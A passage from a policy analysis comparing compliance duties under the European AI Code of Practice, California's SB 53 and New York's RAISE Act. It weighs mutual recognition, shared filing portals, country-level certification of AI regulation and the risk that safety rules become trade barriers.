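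| | European Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required, in more detail than California's |
| Risks beyond weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Serious crimes by the model | Serious crimes by the model |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Same as California |
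| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |

A company could write one framework that meets the most demanding wording and publish it everywhere, much as OpenAI does for Europe and California. It could also meet every reporting deadline in the table with one set of internal deadlines: 24 hours for dangers to life, two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and 72 hours for everything else.

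A company would still have to decide what counts as an incident under each law. Suppose someone uses a model to shut down a regional power grid, causing $300 million of damage but no deaths or injuries. Europe requires a report within two days. The American laws define a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, so the same event might not need to be reported there.

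None of the three accepts a document filed under another in place of its own. California comes closest, because SB 53 lets the state designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, and developers can then follow that rule instead. It has no such provision for European or New York filings. In his August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI's Lehane asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The governor signed SB 53 the next month without that provision.

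The three laws therefore have nearly the same requirements, but there is no mutual recognition between them. If two-thirds of each €300,000 file were common to all three, a developer would pay €200,000 once and €100,000 three times, for a total of €500,000 instead of €900,000. Mutual recognition could remove most of the remaining extra cost. At present, this duplication falls on companies that can easily afford it, because the revenue test exempts smaller developers from the stricter American duties.

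That could change if more states legislate. A Michigan bill would cover any developer that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million across its models in the past year. It would also require outside audits. A well-funded start-up with hardly any revenue could then have to give Michigan much more documentation than California.

Nothing requires the laws to stay alike. CSIS attributes their similarity to the same experts, companies and campaign groups taking part in each debate. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Code. Later amendments could easily make the laws diverge, as California's proposals for testing throughout training would.

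If a federal law replaced the state ones, developers would need only one compliance file for the United States. The White House asked Congress for such a law in March 2026, after setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But if the federal law were weak and overrode stricter state rules, it would save developers money by cutting safety work as well as duplicate paperwork.

A smaller reform is to give firms a single place to file. Many trade agreements commit governments to simplify customs, for example through a "single window" where firms submit all their import and export papers. Lee, Rocha and Ruta's *Trade Facilitation Provisions in Deep Trade Agreements* found that in Peru, the deepest terms of this kind raised the chance of exporting by 3.4% for firms that also imported materials, but had no significant effect on firms that only exported. Because the gains went to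 firms that dealt with customs in both directions, a shared portal for AI incidents would probably be most useful to developers who must report to several regulators.

### Europe's unfinished standards

The AI Act has already harmonised much of Europe's AI regulation by giving a developer one set of duties instead of 27. But the technical standards meant to fill in the Act's details are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, and the first draft reached public consultation only in October 2025. That draft covers quality management systems, the largest cost for many small firms. The missing standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

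Developers of general-purpose models can also show compliance with the Act by following a harmonised standard or, until one exists, the Code of Practice.

The European standards may also differ from the international ones. ISO's 2023 management standard for AI deals largely with risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company with an ISO certificate will therefore probably need to do more work for Europe. The electronics firms in Reyes's study gained when Europe moved towards international standards, so a separate European standard for AI would lose some of that benefit. Europe could limit the loss by accepting ISO evidence for the parts that overlap.

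The Act does allow another country's assessment bodies to check high-risk systems against European rules if the EU has an agreement with that country. This weaker form of mutual recognition would relieve the shortage of European assessors without changing the requirements systems must meet.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Shared documents make compliance cheaper, but they don't help when a country refuses to regulate. To address this, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues (2023), proposes an International AI Organization. It would check each country's regulation of civilian AI against minimum standards and certify the countries that meet them. National regulators would still supervise their own developers.

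Member states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those countries, and the organisation could require countries to adopt both bans to be certified. Governments have not set up such an organisation.

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the international campaign against money laundering. In aviation, for example, a United Nations agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States makes a similar assessment, and airlines from countries that fail it cannot add routes to the United States. Airlines therefore want their own governments to regulate properly.

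Trager and colleagues' scheme addresses both claims. If members also accepted each other's supervision, a developer could prepare one file for its home regulator. Moving to an uncertified country would save the cost of that file but lose the sales in member countries. In the example above, the small developer would save €300,000 by moving and give up €600,000 of operating profit. The incentive to stay depends on how much of the world's demand lies inside the scheme, so the first few members would do little to deter developers from moving.

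### Weights, remote access and hidden AI

An airline can't hide an aircraft from the airport where it lands, but AI is much harder to stop at a border, and how hard depends on how it crosses.

Customs officers can't inspect a gearbox to find out which AI model helped design it, the way they can test beans for pesticide. To enforce a rule on imported goods made with AI, importers would have to collect declarations from their suppliers, who would need them from their own suppliers. This would impose another fixed documentation cost on small manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI development.

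An import ban, like European law, has little power over a developer that gives its model weights away as downloads. Someone can also retrain an uncertified model and publish it under another name, which would hide its origin even from buyers who wanted to check.

*Remote access.* Governments can order payment companies and large customers to avoid an uncertified service, though individuals can still reach it by disguising their location. A developer in an uncertified country can also rent chips in a certified one. To prevent this, governments would have to make cloud companies check who their customers are and what they train. SB 1047 would have required something like this, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act dropped the requirement. According to CSIS, European legislators never seriously considered such duties for computing providers.

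Controlling chips is the stronger tool because a laboratory needs them whether or not it sells anything. A scheme without the United States would leave out most of the world's computing power. If China did not take part, the scheme would face smuggling and Chinese-made chips, as American export controls do.

Certification would have a clear advantage over rules that apply at the point of sale, because national regulators would supervise development itself, including models that a company uses only internally. But a country willing to do without the trade could still host any work it chose.

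### When a safety rule becomes a trade barrier

A government that wants to protect its own AI companies could call a rival's country unsafe. Food and health rules show how easily this can happen, or at least how often exporters suspect it. Of the complaints that governments raised at the World Trade Organization between 1996 and 2005, Fontagné and colleagues classed 84 as about standards and 81 as about testing, inspection and certification. Proving compliance prompted almost as many complaints as the rules did. Only about 5% of all complaints went on to a formal dispute.

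In 2005, the EU complained that American inspectors accepted fruit and vegetables only if growers had used pesticides produced in the United States, some of which were illegal in Europe. The United States replied that the pesticides only had to be on its regulator's approved list. An AI regulator could similarly accept safety tests only from domestic evaluators on a list it controlled.

Powerful countries may also get easier treatment. The European Commission already certifies which countries protect personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The EU's highest court struck down the Commission's approvals of arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020 because the arrangements gave Europeans too little protection from American surveillance. The Commission had evidently found it hard to refuse its largest partner. An international AI body would face the same pressure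 from the countries that own most of the chips.

Chen and Mattoo suggest two limits on blocs that set standards together. First, international trade law should forbid rules of origin that exclude outsiders from mutual recognition without a legitimate reason. Second, countries that harmonise upwards should have to show why an international standard, or the less strict of their original rules, would not be enough. The second limit is harder to apply to AI because regulators often can't yet measure how much safety a stricter rule adds.

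The stepped standards that the World Bank recommends for small firms would also help countries. The Bank gives the example of vehicle emissions, where Europe moved from Euro 1 to Euro 7 over three decades, and China and India followed the same path. A country without an AI regulator could likewise start with a basic certificate that required incident reporting and protection of model weights, then gain wider access to members' markets as its supervision improved.
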